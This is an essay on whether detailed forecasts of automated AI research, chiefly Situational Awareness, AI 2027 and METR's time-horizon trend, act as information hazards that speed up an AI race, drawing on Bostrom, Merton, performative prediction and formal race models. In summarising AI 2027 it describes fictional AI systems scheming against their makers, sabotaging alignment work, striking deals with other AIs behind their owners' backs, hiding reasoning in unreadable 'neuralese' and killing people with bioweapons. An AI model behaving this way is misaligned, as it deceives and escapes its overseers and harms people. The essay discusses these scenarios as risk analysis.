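# Could publishing detailed forecasts of automated AI research accelerate the risks they describe?

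## What are forecasts of automated AI research, and what do they contain?

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, including writing code, running experiments and eventually building their own successors. Many researchers worry about it because AI systems that speed up AI research could produce better systems that speed it up further, and AI capability could then rise very fast. The statistician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". In the past few years, several writers, most of them aiming to warn, have published detailed forecasts of how and when automated AI research may arrive, with dates, mechanisms or a storyline.

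The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information could cause harm or help someone cause it. Weapon designs are a clear example. Forecasts of automated AI research are a harder case. Governments and the public cannot prepare for an intelligence explosion that nobody has described to them, and vague descriptions are easy to dismiss, so someone who wants to warn them has good reason to be specific. But those specifics may also bring the danger closer, because they would be useful to an investor, a rival company or a defence ministry that wanted to be first to automate AI research, and because AI developers train their models on text from the internet, including forecasts.

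### Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays totaling about 165 pages. Until that spring he had worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He worked there on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

Aschenbrenner's forecast extrapolates from three trends. The computing power behind the best models had been growing roughly threefold a year. Better algorithms contributed a further gain of about threefold, so effective computing power was growing about tenfold a year. Models also improved through what he calls "unhobbling", such as giving a chatbot tools and letting it work through a long task. He projected that if these trends continued, AI systems would be able to do an AI researcher's job by around 2027. A company could then run millions of copies and make a decade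 of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

The later essays add policy recommendations to the forecast. Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal them, and that the United States and its allies had to win the race with a healthy lead, partly to have time for safety work. He thought no startup could handle superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. He predicted that the US government would start a national project by 2027 or 2028, and argued that it should.

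### AI 2027

Ten months later Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote their forecast as a story, much of it month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo had also worked at OpenAI, and after leaving in 2024 founded a research group, the AI Futures Project. An earlier scenario of Kokotajlo's, from 2021, had held up well. Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, admired it while listing its misses: it put American chip export controls well over a year too late and expected a rise in AI propaganda that had not come. (Scott Alexander, a blogger, also rewrote *AI 2027* to make it readable.)

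*AI 2027* argues that society was nowhere near ready for superintelligence and that very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through its development. It was meant to fill that gap. Its authors wrote one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the companies and governments involved in a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

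The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has far less computing power. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has goals of its own. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their alignment work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo about it to the *New York Times*. With DeepCent two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the system.

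The scenario then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, wrongly believing that it has solved alignment, as Kokotajlo explained in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. American and Chinese AI systems later strike a bargain without involving their owners and build a joint successor. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), by the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, quotes the passage in which this successor releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 because people are in its way. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, according to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It then rebuilds from more transparent models. Humans keep control, but Alexander expected power to go by default to a few dozen technology magnates and officials.

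AI 2027 states that its scenario is not a recommendation, and its authors do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but it was not their median guess, and most of them expected the explosion somewhat later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

### The progress multiplier

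The quantity that drives the plot is what the authors call the AI R&D progress multiplier. In early 2026 of the scenario it stands at 1.5, which means that OpenBrain makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would have made in 1.5 weeks without it. The figure takes in everything that research requires, including the wait for experiments to finish. It then climbs:

| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | AI systems doing the research |
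|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | 3 | Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 200,000 copies of Agent-3 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 250,000 copies of Agent-3 |
| September 2027 | about 50 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 |

The multiplier covers only algorithms, which are assumed to supply about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power and does not speed up, so a multiplier of 10 gives (10 + 1) / 2, or a bit over five times the normal pace overall. The multiplier also measures only relative speed, and research can run out of things to find. Suppose human researchers had been halving the cost of training a given model every year. A multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, but if only five to ten halvings are possible before reaching physical limits, progress would stop after 18 to 37 days.

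Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over how much limits like the need for experiments and good judgment slow research. The scenario already assumes that they slow it quite a lot. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at thirty times human speed, but its research is only four times faster because coding isn't the only bottleneck. Someone who thinks that experiments and judgment matter even more than this will expect slower progress, and perhaps no explosion.

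### Measurements

Scenarios describe what may happen, while other publications report what AI systems can do now. The best-known series of these reports comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. They found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

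In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 27 is a little under five doublings in twenty months, or one about every four months, which is close to the reported rate given that the tasks changed.

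The trend in these figures is more reliable than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, including the uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

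The test tasks are also tidier than most work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse on the tasks in METR's November tests that call for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff thought useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, horizons derived from METR's trend were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and those on the trajectory in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times longer than either. These findings count against reading a time horizon as the length of job that a manager can hand to an AI, but they don't refute METR's measurements, because a company's messy projects differ from self-contained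 test tasks.

One recent case suggests that measurements, like scenarios, can be risky to publish. In autumn 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, a leading AI company, which had the right to redact non-public information from the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

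### Current timelines

The forecasts have already changed because of the report on Anthropic, and they had changed considerably before it. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo then compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

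The forecast dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines only slightly in August, soon after the group released another scenario, *AI 2040*.

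In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given such a figure less than a 4% chance by that date. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

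Their simple extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027. They hurried the post out and said it might contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who shares most of their worries, put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It seems fair to treat all these dates as provisional, because they shifted by years in one direction and then most of the way back within twelve months, and because the largest single shift came from a report whose best evidence few people have seen.

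### Seven ingredients

It helps to separate the parts of a detailed forecast because they could do different kinds of good and harm. *AI 2027* contains all seven parts listed below.

1. Dates. A superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December.
2. Trend data. The authors cite METR's finding that time horizons doubled every seven months up to 2024 and every four months after that, and extend the line.
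3. The causal mechanism. AI systems speed up research on algorithms, the research yields better AI systems, and scarce computing power acts as the brake. The progress multiplier puts numbers on this.
4. Technical ideas. One is "neuralese", which lets a model carry its reasoning forward as long lists of numbers instead of written words, so that it can think at greater length but people can no longer read along. Another is iterated distillation and amplification: spend a lot of computing power to get unusually good answers from a model, train a new model to produce such answers cheaply, and repeat.
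5. Security weaknesses. OpenBrain starts out able to stop only low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups. A side box then describes, with figures, how Chinese agents might use an insider's access to copy Agent-2's weights in under two hours.
6. Strategic claims about who wins. By mid-2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent 10%, yet theft keeps DeepCent close enough that a pause by OpenBrain alone could hand China the lead.
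7. The story. Agent-4 schemes against its makers, they catch it, and a committee has to choose.

Other publications contain fewer of these ingredients. *Situational Awareness* has the first six and only fragments of a story. METR's time-horizon papers are nearly all trend data, and the AI Futures Project's timeline updates consist mostly of dates, trends and the mechanism. Only some of the ingredients in *AI 2027* were new. It took neuralese from a 2024 paper by Meta researchers, and it notes that Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo had already learned by a form of distillation and amplification. METR had published its trend a few weeks before the scenario came out. The milestone dates and the story of Agent-4 were original to *AI 2027*.

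## How could publishing a forecast help to bring it about?

A forecast can affect AI research only if someone who reads or hears about it acts differently as a result. For example, an executive might move engineers to a new project, or a minister might fund a data centre. It matters which part of the forecast prompted them, because a writer can easily leave out some parts, while others are the reason for writing it.

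### Types of information hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts hazards partly by the form in which information travels. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is useful even without details. The idea of a fission bomb, or the news that someone else has built one, may be enough to guide a well-equipped team of physicists. An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to something already public. An attacker has to search many options for a good one, so defenders who discuss their worst weakness at length make that search easier.

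Bostrom's other three forms are less obvious. A template hazard arises when people copy an example, such as a rival firm's way of organising its work. A signalling hazard arises from what a message reveals about its sender. For example, able academics may avoid a subject because cranks like it. An evocation hazard arises when a vivid account can provoke reactions that dry prose would not.

Bostrom was not writing about forecasts of automated AI research, but the ingredients of *AI 2027* fit his types fairly well:

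| Ingredient | Main type of hazard | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Attention | A near date makes waiting look costly |
| Trend data | Data at first, attention once public | Investors and rivals can plan around the pace |
| Causal mechanism | Idea for newcomers, attention for everyone else | Automating research looks like the way to win |
| Technical ideas | Idea | Developers get methods to try |
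| Security weaknesses | Data and attention | Spies get help in choosing a target |
| Strategic claims | Attention | AI looks like a contest with one winner |
| Story | Evocation and template | Readers can picture a race and their part in it |

(The story might also act as a template for AI systems that train on it, which is a separate route to harm.)

The data hazards of these forecasts are small compared with those of a virus's genome. Nobody can build a superhuman AI researcher from a table of progress multipliers, and the nearest thing to a recipe in *AI 2027* is its side box on stealing model weights. Most of the risk comes from the attention the forecasts attract. That risk is harder to deal with than a dangerous figure, which an editor can delete, because a warning has to attract attention to work.

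### Four kinds of reader

AI companies have the least to learn about the technology from a forecast, but it could still change their priorities. Suppose an executive reads that the first company to use AI for its own research will pull far ahead. The executive moves computing power and staff from customer products to research automation, the company's models improve sooner, and competitors notice and do the same. Companies could copy this strategy from OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027. Those that are behind may gain more from it than the leader, since they learn what to copy. Bostrom calls the leader's loss a competitiveness hazard, but the faster progress across the whole field is a bigger problem for everyone else.

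Most investors can't judge a technical paper, but they can follow a story with dates in it. If they come to think that one company could have a decisive lead within two or three years, they may tolerate heavy losses until then and invest more. Companies use the money to buy chips, which add to AI progress directly and also let researchers run more experiments, and a shortage of experiments is what holds back research on algorithms. Investors who believe a forecast may therefore speed up what it describes more directly than other readers can.

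A forecast could lead governments to slow automated AI research or to speed it up. Officials who become convinced that an intelligence explosion is near might require safety tests before companies automate their research. They might also rush permits for power stations and start a national project to reach it before other countries, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner recommended in *Situational Awareness*.

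A rival government that reads the same forecast learns, or is reminded, that a small lead could be decisive, that its own companies are short of chips, and that stealing a model's weights could make up the difference. Bostrom calls this an enemy hazard. His discussion of arms races also explains why the leader may gain little by speeding up in response. Secrets may leak faster as the gap between leader and follower widens, so a leader can never stay more than about one generation ahead. Faster research then brings both countries to more destructive weapons sooner without changing the gap. Under those conditions, a leader should advance as slowly as it can while keeping an adequate lead. *AI 2027* describes this kind of leakage, but a reader who remembers only OpenBrain's narrow lead may decide to speed up.

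These readers also watch one another. American officials who doubt a forecast may still act on it if they think that officials in Beijing believe it. (Whether rivals who know more about a race also take more risks in it is a further question, which economists have studied with formal models.)

Any step in these causal chains can fail. The company may have planned to automate its research anyway, or a shortage of chips may have limited the investor more than any lack of enthusiasm. The effect of publication is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

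### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Bostrom limited his typology to true information. Forecasts fit it awkwardly, because nobody knows at publication whether a forecast will come true, and publishing it may affect whether it does.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton described the best-known version of this problem in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and ruin it by rushing to withdraw their savings. The bank would otherwise have survived for years, but whoever started the rumour can cite its failure as proof. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

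Merton's example of war is closer to an AI race. Two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each treats the other's moves as offensive and its own as defensive, both stockpile weapons, and the expectation of war helps to cause one. In a footnote he also mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because of how it changes people's behaviour. Anyone who publishes a warning hopes it will prove self-defeating in this way.

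Merton used "self-fulfilling" for prophecies that start out false. It makes sense to use the word more broadly here, because publishing a forecast of automated AI research could make the event more likely, or bring it forward, even if the forecast was not false to begin with. Scholars have often rediscovered the idea under other names. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter by the sociologist Michael Biggs, lists several, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

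*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts a distinction by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie that helps in judging whether a forecast has been self-fulfilling. People may simply use a theory or model, their use of it may change how they behave, or that change may make the world more like the model, as happened when options traders adopted the Black-Scholes-Merton pricing model. An executive who quotes *AI 2027* in an interview has only used it. If the executive also reorganised a research department because of it, the scenario would have changed behaviour, but it would be self-fulfilling only if the reorganisation brought an intelligence explosion closer. A government that read the same scenario and restricted AI research would have changed its behaviour in the opposite direction.

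A forecast of an intelligence explosion can influence some of the conditions for one by changing what people believe. Those beliefs affect how much money goes into automating research, how hurriedly companies do it and whether governments step in. But they don't affect whether AI systems can replace slow experiments and good research judgment. If AI systems can't, excitement about the forecast won't produce an explosion, though it could still produce a reckless race towards one.

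Merton thought that a self-fulfilling prophecy stops only when people give up the assumption that started it, and he doubted that educational campaigns alone could get them to do so. In an AI race, the assumption is that the other side will press ahead whatever happens. A forecast that treats this as settled reinforces it, but including a plausible way for the racers to stop, as *AI 2027* tried to do with its slowdown ending, at least gives readers an alternative.

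### Can a public forecast be accurate?

If people react to forecasts, it isn't obvious that a public forecast of human behaviour can ever be right. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible for this reason. Grunberg and Modigliani answered this objection in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon the same year in his work on election polls.

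*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out Grunberg and Modigliani's reasoning. If P is the published forecast and R(P) is the outcome after everyone has reacted to it, a correct public forecast is a value P* for which P* = R(P*), called a fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that one exists if R is continuous (small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump) and bounded (the outcome stays within limits).

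A graph shows why this works for probabilities, with the published probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting true probability on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 100%. The curve can't start below 0 on the left or finish above 100% on the right. If it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal line where the two probabilities are equal.

The proof fails without continuity. Suppose any forecast below 50% leaves governments complacent, so the true chance of a reckless race is 60%, while any forecast of 50% or more brings a crackdown that cuts it to 30%. Then no published number is correct. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a more general model of markets and found that a correct forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Even where one exists, the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe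 the forecast, and Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters may never learn this.

Palacio-Vera's model helps to explain how people will react to a forecast. It contains "trackers", who cooperate if they expect others to cooperate, and "hermits", who cooperate only if they think the common good is in danger. If nearly everyone is a tracker, expectations are self-fulfilling, as in a bank run, and the forecaster's main problem is getting people to believe the forecast. A large share of hermits makes expectations less self-fulfilling. An AI company that races only because it expects its rivals to race is a tracker, and a government that intervenes once it sees the danger is a hermit. Whether a forecast speeds up a race or slows it down may depend on which of the two it influences more.

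### A worked example

The following numbers are purely an illustration. Suppose that a reckless race to automate AI research has a 20% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast. Each percentage point of probability in a published forecast then shifts the true chance by *s* points. A correct public forecast *p* has to satisfy

p = 0.2 + s·p, which gives p = 0.2 / (1 − s).

If *s* is 0.5, the forecast mostly attracts racers. If *s* is −0.5, it mostly prompts people to prevent the race.

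| | s = 0.5 | s = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance if nobody publishes | 20% | 20% |
| True chance after someone publishes "20%" | 30% | 10% |
| Correct public forecast | 40% | about 13% |

Publishing the correct forecast doubles the risk in the first case and cuts it by a third in the second. Both forecasts are equally accurate, so comparing them only with outcomes would not show which forecaster had done harm. That would require an estimate of *s*, or of the 20% chance if nobody had published.

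The middle row also shows how a forecaster can go wrong by ignoring the effect of publication. A published forecast of 20% will turn out to have been too low if it attracts racers and too high if it works as a warning, so a successful warning will look like an exaggeration.

If the forecaster keeps updating, the published figure in the first case rises from 20% to 30%, then 35%, then 37.5%, and approaches 40%. A stronger reaction raises this end point. Once *s* reaches 0.8, the only forecast consistent with its own effects is 100%, as in Merton's bank run.

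Machine learning researchers now study this process under the name "performative prediction". *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks an applicant may default on a loan and charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the outcomes that its own use produces. Repeatedly retraining a model on new data works like the updating forecaster above. The paper proves that this retraining settles on a stable point if the measure of error is suitably well-behaved and outcomes don't react too strongly to changes in the model.

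Their simplest case is a biased coin whose bias shifts with the prediction, and its stable point has the same algebra as the illustration. When predictions reinforce themselves, a prediction more extreme than the stable one has a smaller error, because it pushes the coin towards certainty and makes it easier to predict. Rewarding forecasters for accuracy alone could therefore, in principle, reward them for making the event happen.

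Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to Morgenstern's question. He showed that a learning algorithm can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however people react to them, even if a slight change in the prediction changes the reaction abruptly. The algorithm handles such abrupt changes by choosing at random among several predictions. He also showed that these predictions can pass every statistical test of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes, which makes them nearly worthless.

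These methods need many rounds of prediction and outcome, as when a hospital predicts heart disease in thousands of patients. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops more of the earlier conditions, but it too concerns algorithms that learn over repeated rounds. An intelligence explosion would happen at most once, so nobody can learn by trial and error how the world reacts to forecasts of it. So even if the AI Futures Project grades its own predictions carefully, the grades are not evidence about whether publishing them did harm.

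### What should forecasters publish?

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagines telling a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it too hastily could be disastrous. The friend has to accept the claim about power before the claim about danger makes sense, and the claim about power is also easier to understand. So the friend takes in only the claim about power, and rushes to make sure the right people build powerful AI first.

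Karnofsky calls this the "competition" frame and contrasts it with a "caution" frame, in which a race could leave everyone worse off. He says he has seen this happen several times, but gives no examples. He worries most about governments, especially their national security staff, because he thinks they care more about staying ahead of other countries than about dangers to the whole world. On this view, hype about AI is harmful when it leaves out the danger. Saying "AI is dangerous" isn't enough, because it also makes AI sound powerful. Readers need to understand that an AI system could turn on the people who built it, which is a reason not to build it first.

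One argument favors more detailed forecasts. Karnofsky wants readers to understand the risks well enough to defend their view in a long discussion, and he suggests describing the world after an AI-driven explosion in technology as realistically as possible. Bostrom makes a similar general point that when partial information is dangerous, the remedy may be to supply the rest.

Karnofsky also took precautions with his earlier series on AI. He referred to a century in the title because he expected such a long period to excite the wrong people less. He explained the danger of misaligned AI before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive, and he accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them. He rejects the view that raising awareness has done more harm than good so far. He thinks that without it, the world might have had more time, but almost nobody would have been working on the risks.

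By this standard *AI 2027* does well to show Agent-4 scheming against its own makers, but less well to put in its title a year that was then less than two years away. *Situational Awareness* discusses the danger too, but its main advice is to win. Even when a forecast attaches the danger to the hype, readers can separate them again, as Karnofsky's story shows. For example, an investor can take the progress multipliers from *AI 2027* and forget about Agent-4.

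Some evidence suggests that officials are more open to warnings than Karnofsky feared. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares describes asking prominent people to endorse a book he co-wrote about the danger from AI. The response from the national security community was much stronger than he expected. But people who endorse a book are not a random sample, and an official can fear AI and still want to have it before China does.

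Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose organisation then included the team that became METR, defended a different kind of publication in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued that sharing information about what AI systems can and can't do significantly reduces the risks, even though it may attract more investment in AI. This information included test tasks, results, accounts of strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements in AI agent design that testers can't separate from the results.

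Christiano's first reason was that people need to understand AI capabilities in order to respond to them. His second, independent reason was that some improvements in AI agents were good for safety, because agents that work through steps in plain language are easier to supervise. Critics replied that companies would soon train agents on whole tasks and that the readable steps would disappear. This happens in *AI 2027* when OpenBrain adopts neuralese. The critics' reply doesn't affect the first reason, which is the stronger of the two. That reason supports publishing trend data, but it gives little support for publishing speculation about new training methods or a dramatic story.

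Some alignment researchers would publish almost nothing. Far more people and money go into making AI more capable than into making it safe, so these researchers expect nearly any useful idea about AI to help capabilities more than alignment. They would publish a text only if it helped alignment more. They think labelling an idea as dangerous doesn't make it safe to share, since readers can infer from the label that the idea is powerful. They also think that repeating an idea that is already public can do harm by making it better known. They would share research privately among people they trust, although they concede that no system for doing so exists.

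One reply is that AI companies already have more ideas than they can test. They lack evidence about which ones work, and an untested suggestion doesn't provide it. Another reply is that secrecy could hurt safety research more than openness helps capabilities research. Suppose that capabilities researchers outnumber equally able safety researchers by ten to one. If every safety researcher moved to capabilities research, it would speed up by only about 10%, whereas secrecy could easily slow safety research by half. Defenders of secrecy point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. It came partly out of safety research, and it helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a popular product. How much it sped up the field is still disputed.

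Bostrom also gives two general reasons to be wary of secrecy: restrictions on information have often served special interests, and each convenient exception to the norm of reporting the truth weakens that norm.

For technical research, the replies seem to me stronger than the case for silence. They apply less well to forecasts, because a forecast that persuades investors or a government could move far more money than its author's own research would. But near-total secrecy suits forecasts even worse, because a warning shared only with trusted colleagues doesn't reach the people it is meant to warn.

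### Do the labs already know all this?

One defence of detailed forecasts is that AI companies already know what is in them. The mechanism, neuralese and METR's trend were all public before *AI 2027* came out, which answers most of the concern about idea hazards, at least for the leading labs.

The objection that labs already know what a forecast would tell them doesn't cover everything they might learn, because each lab knows its own methods better than its rivals'. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to protect this kind of knowledge. The objection is therefore weaker for measurements from inside a company than for scenarios by outsiders. Unlike scenarios, such measurements can also show that something works.

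The objection also depends on readers underestimating the chance of a race before they see the forecast. The formula in the worked example implies that they would expect no race at all if nothing were published. Suppose instead that they would put the chance at *b* and react only to the difference between the forecast and *b*, so that p = 0.2 + s·(p − b). With *s* at 0.5, the correct forecast is 40% if *b* is zero, 30% if *b* is 10%, and 20% if *b* is 20%. In the last case, readers already hold the right view, so they don't react and publication does no harm.

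But people also react to forecasts that contain nothing new to them. A lab has many promising projects and limited computing power, so its managers may know for years that automating research could be important without making it the priority. A widely discussed forecast can change that. Each company also knows that its rivals have read the same argument, which makes waiting look riskier. Investors and ministers may not have known about the idea at all. The objection that forecasts contain nothing new therefore weakens the case about idea hazards much more than the case about attention hazards.

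Attention hazards shrink as a subject becomes familiar. The tenth widely read forecast of an intelligence explosion probably adds less to the race than the first did and, for the same reason, less as a warning. Trying to suppress a forecast after its release could bring the attention back. Bostrom's example of suppression drawing attention is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

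## Do people in a race take more risks when they know more about it?

People in a race can learn where a rival stands, for example that a Chinese lab has matched the best American model. They can also learn how the whole field is likely to develop, which is mostly what a forecast like *AI 2027* describes. Researchers have built several formal models of races to develop a dangerous technology, and nearly all of them cover only information about rivals. These models are still useful for judging the effects of forecasts, because a forecast can change what racers believe about some of the models' variables.

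### A race that the best team always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) expect the first AI to be extremely powerful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, they model several teams competing to build it. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

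A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Differences in skill decide the race if µ is large, but if µ is small, a team can gain more by skimping on safety than by being skilled.

The paper then finds the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

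If no team knows even its own capability, all *n* teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, this gives s = 1, so both teams take every precaution and there is no risk of disaster.

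If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams skimp on safety and strong ones don't need to. With the same numbers, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the gap between the top two competitors. At e = 1, the runner-up has nothing to lose from a disaster, so it is willing to drop all its precautions. The leader can stay in front only if its safety level is no higher than its lead.

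If two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4 and each knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If they can see each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. But if the runner-up's capability were 0.4, the same openness would reduce the risk from 20% to zero, because the leader would see that it was 1.2 ahead and take every precaution.

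The paper's formulas average over all possible capabilities. With e = 1 and µ = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When two teams can see each other's progress, the added danger when they are close outweighs the reduced danger when one is far behind. With five teams, the race is already so dangerous that seeing each other's progress raises the risk by less than one percentage point.

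Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger, but by their own formulas, knowing rivals' capabilities can reduce the risk when enmity is low and skill matters little. With two teams and both *e* and µ at 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, never face a higher risk than teams with either level of information.

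A team can't learn what its rivals can do from a forecast about the whole field, but it might learn something about its own capability. A footnote in the paper explains that AI developers at the time knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it, so they couldn't tell whether they had the right resources. With a convincing account of the route, they would have known. When teams in the two-team example learn their own capability, the risk rises from zero to 33%, a larger increase than when they then learn about their rivals.

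This probably applies more to early forecasts than to new ones, because leading AI companies now have a good deal of evidence about their own progress. A government still deciding whether to enter the race may have much less, and could learn more from a forecast.

### When luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so in their version the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

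exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where *k* is a state's score and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, a 77% chance if *m* is 6 and a 98% chance if *m* is 20. The earlier model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

Whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities then depends on *m*. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, open information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When *m* is high, a tiny lead wins the race, so two close rivals who know each other's capabilities have a strong incentive to skimp on safety. That incentive fades quickly as *m* falls and luck matters more. When capabilities are private, a state that knows it is weak keeps taking risks in case everyone else is stronger, and it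 cuts back much more slowly as *m* falls.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. With the same enmity and capabilities, the 2013 formulas, where *m* is infinite, give a risk of 49% whether or not the teams can see each other.

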